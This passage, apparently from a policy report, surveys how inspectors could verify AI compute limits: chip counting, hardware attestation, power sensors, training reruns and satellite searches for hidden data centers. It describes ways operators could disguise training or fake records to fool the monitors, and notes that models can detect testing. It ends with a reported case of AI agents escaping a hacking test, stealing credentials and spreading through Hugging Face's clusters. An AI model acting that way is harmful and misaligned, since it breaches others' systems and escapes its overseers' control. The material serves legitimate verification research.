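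Winning a dispute may not help a small country much. In the banana dispute, arbitrators allowed Ecuador to retaliate against $201.6 million of European trade a year, slightly more than they allowed the United States. Ecuador never retaliated. It bought too little from Europe for higher tariffs to hurt European exporters much, and the tariffs would have made goods more expensive at home.

Governments may also accept the prescribed penalty instead of changing the illegal policy, and *Pricing Compliance* (Brewster, 2013) argues that they can still look cooperative when they do. This risk is greatest when the penalty only offsets future harm, as WTO penalties do. From 2010, for instance, the United States paid $147.3 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it left the disputed subsidies in place. It ended the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

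Brewster adds that negotiators may want this flexibility, because governments accept more ambitious rules when they can pay to break them in an emergency. This makes much more sense for cotton, where money can compensate the victims fairly well, than for a secret nuclear weapon.

Since December 2019, governments that lose a WTO dispute have often been able to avoid any penalty by appealing. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few were left. A panel's ruling has no legal effect while an appeal is pending, so an appeal that cannot be heard blocks the ruling indefinitely. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, eight days after the WTO published a panel's ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports. The European Union and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but Indonesia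 and the United States have not joined them. In disputes involving countries outside that arrangement, the losing side can again block a ruling, as the European side did in the first two banana cases.

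## Checking declared AI compute

An exporter notices an illegal trade barrier because it loses sales. But if a company secretly uses declared chips to train a banned model, outsiders may see no effect, so inspectors have to check the chips, much as the IAEA checks declared nuclear plants. They need to confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are and that they do only the declared work. Confirming the work is harder than confirming the location, because a chip that has just spent a month on a banned training run looks the same as any other.

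### Counting, sealing and filming

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that governments could start at once. Inspectors would visit each data center, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chips leave. They could compare serial numbers with the owner's list and put seals on the servers to avoid recounting everything on each visit.

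Data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that reveal tampering, like the IAEA's. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms with extra chips.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do together. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a chip that answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would have to watch the equipment and cables but would not need to see any code. The limit would become less useful if developers learned to train large models with less communication between groups.

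### How many chips to check

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and is misusing 1,000 of them, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing them all. By the sampling formula for nuclear material, they need to check

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300 chips

If only 100 chips were misused, inspectors would have to check about 2,950 chips. But 100 H100-equivalents would take eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 290 days for 1,000. As with New START's inspections, sampling is least likely to detect small-scale cheating, which matters least.

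As with nuclear material, the result assumes that the sample is random and unpredictable, that the list is complete and that each check reliably reveals misuse. The last assumption is especially hard to meet for chips, because a chip normally holds no record of last month's work that an inspector could trust, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure the plutonium in a can. If inspectors recognized a misused chip only half the time, they would need about 600 checks.

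### The 2023 design

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early three-part design for giving chips a trustworthy record of their work.

- Snapshots: At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents, and stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it.
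- Transcripts: The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the training run that it came from.
- A chip directory: Governments track chips from the factory and record who owns each one, so that inspectors can choose their sample from a complete list.

Inspectors would also look for physical damage, since an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features but would struggle to hide the traces. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers could remove any storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

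Shavit assumed that a chip in use stores one snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that it stores at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. This is close to the reliable check that the sampling formula requires. For an owner with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine roughly 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days. This estimate applies to runs that reach twice the threshold, because snapshots taken before a run crosses the threshold do not prove a violation.

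Shavit estimated that a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the stock of chips, which has been rising quickly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

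Proposals since 2023 rely less than Shavit's design on the chips to report on themselves, and they add separate monitoring devices. They also cover inference, while Shavit dealt mainly with training. Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so Shavit expected to exempt some chips from monitoring. Researchers have since tested several ways to make that distinction.

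### Security features inside chips

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed three technical ways to check declared compute, to be combined with interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could issue a signed certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced a model. The chip would also keep a protected count of its certificates, so inspectors would notice if the owner withheld one.

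A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic.

This route gives the most direct view of a chip's work, but inspectors have to trust a chip that the suspected violator controls and that a company in the same country may have designed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

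Some of the parts needed to check declared compute already exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would be a weak safeguard against an owner determined to cheat.

### Devices that record traffic

The second route uses network taps, separate devices that record some of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors could add some of these taps to existing data centers, and both sides could examine them beforehand.

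A tap between individual chips would reveal the most, but these connections carry terabytes per second, and manufacturers would have to redesign them. Taps between servers are more practical but show less of the computation. Either type would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record samples or analyze the data as it passes. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

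*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a coded trace of a data center's traffic that doesn't require monitoring the connections between chips. A gateway device computes a hash of each message that enters or leaves the data center and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter, a simple component that diverts part of the light in a fiber, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The owner can therefore confirm that no secrets are leaking, and neither side has to trust the other's processor.

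Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility. With 3,200 requests, they would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of total traffic.

Nobody has built the gateway the paper describes, so its accuracy is unknown and it has not been tested against a deceptive operator. It would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly prevent the training. Inspectors would still have to make sure there were no other cables, and the owner would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required.

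### Sensors that measure power

The third route is to measure chips from outside, mainly through the electricity they use. Inspectors can attach sensors to existing equipment and read the results under the owner's supervision, as happens with IAEA cameras. One sensor per chip would be most precise, but covering every data center this way would take millions of sensors. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

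A power reading shows that chips were busy but does not directly show what they were doing. Baker and colleagues therefore combine the sensors with two other checks: rerunning part of the declared work, and calculating whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.

### Rerunning part of the declared work

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on certain data. During training, it saved checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. They start from the earlier one, repeat the declared training steps and compare the result with the later one. To verify inference, they give the declared model a random sample of the recorded questions and check that it produces the recorded answers. In both cases, they repeat only a small part of the original computation.

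The company will not want to hand over its model, so the rerun has to happen on a cluster that both sides trust. Inspectors would supply and protect the chips, while the company would control what information leaves the building. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

Even when a record is accurate, a rerun may not match it exactly, because small random differences in the hardware add up. Inspectors have to allow some difference, but not so much that false records pass. Researchers have already found ways to produce false records that pass early versions of the test.

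Later work added more checks. For example, inspectors can require the company to start training from verifiably random numbers and use the data in a random order. They can also check whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data unusually well, as a real one should. Baker and colleagues consider these defenses strong but note that researchers have done only limited testing. Random ordering also does not work when a model generates new training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

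### Does the declared work add up?

Rerunning can confirm the work that a company declares, but the company might have left something out. Compute accounting is a way to find such gaps. It resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. In the simplest of Baker and colleagues' three versions, inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active and compare that with

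chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

If the cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents from the earlier example runs for 90 days, the sensors record 21.6 million chip-hours. The company declares one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which inspectors confirm by rerunning parts of it. At 40% of peak speed, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run accounts for 13.9 million chip-hours. The company has to explain the other 7.7 million, which would be enough for a hidden run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

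The result depends heavily on the assumption that chips run at 40% of peak speed. Suppose the company declares a run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which at 40% appears to explain every chip-hour. If its chips actually reach 50%, the run takes only 17.3 million chip-hours and leaves a fifth of the total free for hidden work. Inspectors can assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest company that reaches 40% will appear to have a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained. Actual values range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

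In the other two versions, inspectors use more of the sensor data. In one, they estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, although the relationship between the two is complicated. In the other, they check whether the detailed pattern of power use matches what they would expect from the declared work.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a paper-based version for cloud providers, which rent chips to customers. Twice a year, each provider would calculate every customer's total FLOP from billing and usage records and report it to approved auditors or the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Providers would also need to share information, because a customer may use several of them. The reports could reveal a customer that exceeds a limit, but they rely on the provider's own records, so they are much weaker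 evidence if the provider is helping to hide the work.

### The 2026 experiments

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that software had recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in earlier tests with cooperative operators. The paper found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. Three studies have since included disguised training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software trained to distinguish AI training from other work on GPUs, the usual type of AI chip. The software uses readings that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised ways to disguise training and improved the software in response.

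*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses readings from a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables. An operator who controls the computer could falsify its built-in readings, but would have to tamper with the probe to falsify the probe's readings. The recordings cover 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the detector examples only of the declared work, not of training. The detector flagged anything that didn't match those examples.

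| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | June | September | November |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of monitoring, usually within about 3 seconds |
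| Detection of disguised training | 43% in the hardest case | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | At least 99.9% |

Kimpson's high detection rate is not directly comparable with the others because the disguises did not adapt to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the kind that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% with an additional rule, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one. Their disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would hinder even an operator who escaped detection.

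Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. An operator who only rents the chips probably can't, but preventing an owner from doing so requires protective hardware. Their detector is the only one of the three that was tested on several types of GPU, and it was consistently more than 90% accurate when they trained it on one data center GPU model and tested it on another.

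False alarms could be a serious problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training. Among 100,000 chips with 1,000 misused, it would flag roughly 990 of the misused chips and 3,000 of the others. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 GPUs would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips trigger alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. This would work well only if false alarms did not also cluster, for example after a software update.

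Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail without any sign of trouble. It depends on reference recordings of the declared work. In one test, the recordings used to teach the detector what was normal left out some of this work, but those used to set the alarm threshold included part of what was missing. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. Training during the reference recordings can have the same effect, so inspectors have to control how the recordings are made. They should also run known training periodically to check that the monitor detects it. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, compared with 100% for the working one. But this test does not expose every fault, because some monitors that detect ordinary training still miss disguised training.

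An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be harmless. Inspectors would have to ask the operator about it, much as the IAEA asks about a discrepancy in a plant's accounts.

All three experiments are far smaller than the systems an agreement would cover. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on a single GPU. Power readings may work better alongside the other checks. Kimpson reports from related research that inspectors can estimate a much tighter upper limit on hidden compute if they both measure power and rerun the declared work.

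### What inspectors could use now

The estimates below assume that governments allow the necessary access and that someone pays for the development.

| Method | Readiness | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Now | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Software that recognizes training | Now with cooperative operators; more engineering needed for deceptive ones | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
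| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
| Gateway that fingerprints traffic | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration device | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* |
| Secure processor added to existing AI chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
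| Tamper-resistant operation counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely | Aarne and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Reruns on a mutually trusted cluster | No date; needs trusted clusters and better tests for false records | Baker and colleagues |

These methods need years of development, but Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. They expect that a determined state could get around all three technical routes until researchers make substantial progress. Shavit likewise presented the 2023 design as a set of problems to solve. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors can reliably check a training transcript when its owner is willing to spend heavily on faking it.

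Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors cannot trust a chip's own report, for example, they can go into the data center and look. But AI companies keep some of their most valuable secrets there, and a rival government's inspectors are the people they least want to let in. Most of the tools that could check a company's work without exposing its secrets still need development, so the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe would be most severe in the early years of an agreement.

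## Finding undeclared AI data centers

Checks on declared data centers cannot reveal undeclared chips, just as visits to Iraq's declared reactors did not reveal its hidden nuclear program. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for both hidden data centers and large collections of chips spread over many places.

Inspectors can search for undeclared data centers either by tracking chips from the factory and noticing when some never reach a declared data center, or by looking for the buildings.

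### Following chips from the factory

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. A packaging plant joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Very few companies can make these parts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, TSMC of Taiwan makes and packages the logic dies, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten write that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

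Packaging plants and memory factories are probably the best places to measure AI chip production. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies go into products such as phones, so inspectors counting logic dies would have to pick out the few meant for AI.

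In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. Inspectors could then calculate a balance much like the one for nuclear material:

chips unaccounted for = chips packaged − chips scrapped − chips in storage or transit − chips installed at declared sites

Unlike plutonium, chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers, so the gap should be zero if the records are right.

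Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work even under a low compute threshold, because it follows each chip. But a low threshold leaves much less room for error. If inspectors lost track of one chip in a thousand from a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 20,000 could exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in less than five months, and one of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide a plant large and complex enough to make frontier AI chips, and an agreement could halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. The agreement would also need China's cooperation, since Huawei sells its own AI chips.

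Tracking has to continue after installation. Besides site visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest having chips report their location. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This could show that a chip has left the continent, but not that it has moved to another building in the same city. The method also relies on a secret key inside the chip, and today's chips may not protect that key well enough against a government.

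Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for data centers, partly because a developer may be able to split a training run among several sites. The run would need the same number of chips regardless of how many sites the developer used.

### Chips that already exist

Tracking new chips does not reveal where chips already sold are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 to the companies that own them. The data centers Epoch AI had identified held only 15%.

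Finding the owners of AI compute is fairly easy because there are so few large ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But a sales record does not show where the buyer installed the chips or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute from cloud companies.

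Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents could pass even 10^27 FLOP in a month. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center by compute in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, has about 1.1 million. The count also relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. A government that joined an agreement could order companies to open their sales records, which would give inspectors much better data than Epoch AI has.

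Epoch AI has since found many more sites. By December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79% (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). Epoch AI achieved this mainly with public sources, but most of the owners were not hiding, and many had announced their projects or applied for building permits. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps 86 of the sites, notes that only three are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. So public information is weakest in one of the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement.

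### Looking for the buildings

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents produce about 10 megawatts of it, and cooling equipment on that scale is hard to miss. Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images:

- Cooling units, which usually look like boxes with rows of fans and stand on the roof or beside the building.
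- Backup generators, long boxes lined up along the walls.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

A 10-megawatt data center stands out because it has so much cooling equipment for its size. Its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large chiller plants. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers is unusual.

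A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1 megawatt of power and can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits into a 12-meter container and can be cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit on a test of image-recognition software by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be well below 10. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one open study.

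The limit could be too optimistic in other ways. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The test also didn't include anyone trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

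Finding a data center in a large country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes ordinary satellite images as poorly suited to finding new sites but better for following construction at known ones. In April 2025, for instance, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundation were still missing.

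Images can therefore help inspectors check declarations as well as find undeclared sites. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from the number and size of its cooling units. At a Google data center in Omaha, it calculated that seven cooling towers had a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Its estimates of the electrical power available to the computers are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to expose an owner who declares half the real number of chips, but not one who leaves out a tenth.

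### Heat, electricity and other signals

Thermal satellites can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show heat from individual parts of the site. The largest mine there uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, so the image does not show that the method would work for a 10-megawatt site. Thermal images also may not distinguish AI data centers from bitcoin mines, because the two give off heat in similar ways.

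Undeclared data centers can be hard to pick out from electricity records. Data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and bitcoin mines also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 bitcoin mines and similar sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. A 0.1-megawatt load would not stand out among the millions of other commercial customers in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need the records, which utilities in the suspected country might not hand over.

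Network monitoring and ground sensors help less with the search. In a training run, most data travels between chips inside the building, so monitoring outside networks would reveal little of it. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or radio emissions have to be close to the site, so inspectors must already suspect it. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but only with access to the country's airspace.

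### How the threshold affects detection

The compute threshold determines whether a violator needs a building that satellites can recognize. The earlier formula for the size of a training run also gives the number of chips needed to reach a threshold in a given time. The table uses the same chip speed and 40% utilization, and assumes that each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the power for other equipment.

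| Training threshold | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 9.5 months | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 8 years | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 79 years | 80,000 | 80 MW |

To pass 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator would need a site that uses eight times the 10-megawatt limit. At 10^26 FLOP, the site would be slightly below the limit, and at 10^24 it would use about as much power as a medium-sized shop with a lot of refrigeration. These figures may overstate how easy such sites would be to find. Epoch AI says most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at nearly twice the speed assumed here. If the chips still reached 40% of their top speed, a violator would need about half as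 many.

Proposals therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on finding buildings. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is at the detection limit. *Keep the Future Human* sets its limit ten times higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need at least five years to reach the training limit. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, which 100 chips could do in a month. Satellites would not find a cluster of 16 or even 100 chips, so detection would have to rely on chip tracking and on reports from people who know about a violation.

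A higher threshold also gives inspectors more time. Suppose that satellites, chip records and informants together have a 20% chance per year of exposing a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the cluster needs eight years to reach it, the chance of finding the cluster before then is about 83%. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster could reach in a month, the chance is less than 2%.

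Raising the threshold makes an agreement easier to monitor, but only by permitting larger training runs. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, a ban that starts at 10^27 FLOP does not stop anyone from training it, however well inspectors enforce the ban.

### Why the problem gets harder

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required halves every year, an agreement that starts with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to lower it to 10^25 after a little over three years to cover the same models. A violator who wanted to finish training within a year would then need 800 chips instead of 8,000, and could house them in a building that looks much like a supermarket from above.

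Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 8 megawatts.

Distributed training could make individual sites smaller still. Low-bandwidth methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and send each other less data, so the groups do not have to share a building. Import AI (2025) describes Google DeepMind tests in which such a method produced models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters that were roughly as good as those from ordinary training. Frontier models are far larger, so the results do not show that a violator could train one this way. But Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor sites as small as 5,000 chips, or about 5 megawatts.

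MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep distributed training secret if inspectors combined several methods. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion because its proposed agreement depends on it. Still, distributing the training makes only the buildings harder to find. The violator must obtain all the same chips, and more sites mean more staff and suppliers who might notice something.

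A hidden project may also be a smaller risk than a breakdown of the agreement itself. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defense of a plan for slowing AI development, makes this claim. It is plausible if the hidden project has far less compute than the open ones had, but less reassuring if a few hundred chips are enough to build something dangerous.

### Inspecting a suspect site

Satellites cannot distinguish an AI data center from a bitcoin mine with similar cooling, but an inspector inside the building can. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. They classify these inspections as a way to check monitored facilities, however, and their list of methods for finding hidden ones includes no right to enter a building. Without that right, inspectors often could not confirm whether a suspicious image shows an AI data center.

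It is hard to decide how much evidence to require before an inspection. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings of the right size, and one is an undeclared data center. Image software recognizes 90% of data centers but also wrongly flags 1% of other buildings, or about 100 in this case. A check of electricity records identifies 90% of data centers and wrongly flags 5% of other buildings. If the two methods' errors are independent, both would flag only about five of the other buildings, and there is an 81% chance that both would flag the data center. Inspectors would then have about six buildings to visit, and at most one would be the data center.

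Large cooling units and a steady power load would produce some of the same false positives, because a bitcoin mine or a bank's data center has both. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless describe the two signals as independent. Chip records would add more, because they can distinguish a company that has bought AI chips from one that has not. If a firm cannot account for 5,000 chips and also owns a building with unexplained cooling equipment, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

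If inspectors find nothing at most suspect sites, an agreement should not treat each visit as an accusation. The IAEA's complementary access is therefore a better model than the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested. An AI agreement could let its treaty organization request a visit whenever, for example, two kinds of evidence point to the same site. The owner could first offer an explanation, such as a contract with a bitcoin company, and the inspectors could confirm it on site.

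These visits would also expose fewer secrets than monitoring a declared data center. Inspectors mainly need to know whether the building contains AI chips and roughly how many, so they do not need to see any models or data. In a factory or hospital, they could inspect only the rooms with enough power and cooling for a cluster. A military base would be harder to inspect, because even walking through the building might reveal valuable information.

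Inspectors would have to arrive quickly, since chips are much easier to move than uranium enrichment plants. Even if the chips were gone, the owner would have to explain the transformers and chillers left behind. If inspectors found undeclared chips, they could compare the serial numbers with production records to learn where tracking failed, then look for other chips that disappeared at the same point. The agreement could require the owner to put the undeclared chips under monitoring or dismantle them.

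## Who would notice a violation of an AI compute agreement

Satellites and chip records could miss a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips, so inspectors may have to rely on someone else to notice it. Dai asks whether the victims of a violation can easily see the harm and its source, and whether their governments will act for them. These questions help to identify who that someone could be.

### The victims of a forbidden training run

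If a government lets a company train a model ten times larger than an agreement allows, the main victims are the other member states. They have held back their own developers and may now face a stronger rival or a dangerous AI system. Because they are governments, they can defend their own interests without having to persuade anyone else to do it.

Nobody loses sales or falls ill while a model is being trained in another country. The violator could also keep the finished model to itself and use it only for its own AI research. As Baker and colleagues point out, this would delay any visible effect on the outside world.

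If a company released a surprisingly capable model, its rivals would notice, but they could not tell how much compute had gone into it, because the company might have found a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. One is to test new models for unexplained gains in capability. The paper treats such a gain only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a model will be, and because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

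A forbidden training run therefore falls in the same category as secret nuclear programs in Dai's table. The theory predicts that states will either monitor each other or fund a treaty organization to do it.

This prediction may rest on a wrong assumption, because a government with a large AI industry may have mixed feelings about compute limits, as many governments do about environmental rules. If such a government sees violations mainly as a commercial problem, Dai's theory implies that it will give inspectors less money and authority than nuclear inspectors have.

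Nobody can test the prediction directly, since no agreement limits AI compute. But AI already harms outsiders in two other ways, and these cases give some idea of how much victims can detect.

### When firms find that others have copied their models

A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions through its public interface and uses the replies as training data. The technique is common and often legitimate, but a company that uses it to copy a competitor's model can save much of the cost of developing its own.

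The owner of the copied model has a good chance of noticing, because all the questions used to copy it pass through the owner's servers. A single question looks like ordinary use, so the owner has to search for patterns across many accounts and then work out who controls them. That takes more effort than noticing a shipment stuck at a border.

American firms detected such copying, and in September 2026 US agencies publicly named six Chinese companies. As in a trade dispute, firms found the problem and their government took it up, which fits Dai's theory. The main difference is that a WTO panel would judge a trade complaint, but no neutral body judged this accusation.

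However, copying is weak evidence of whether a developer is complying with a compute limit. The American firm sees the questions but not the training run that uses the answers. That run may even stay below the threshold, since copying can reduce the compute a developer needs.

### AI agents on other people's websites

Victims have had more trouble tracing harm from AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In July 2026 an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It used a malicious dataset to run its own code, stole login credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

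Hugging Face's monitoring software detected the intrusion, and the company's own AI tools then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, stated that the company still did not know which model was responsible. Like the fishing crews in Dai's theory, Hugging Face could see the harm but not its source. Five days later, according to Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible and had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

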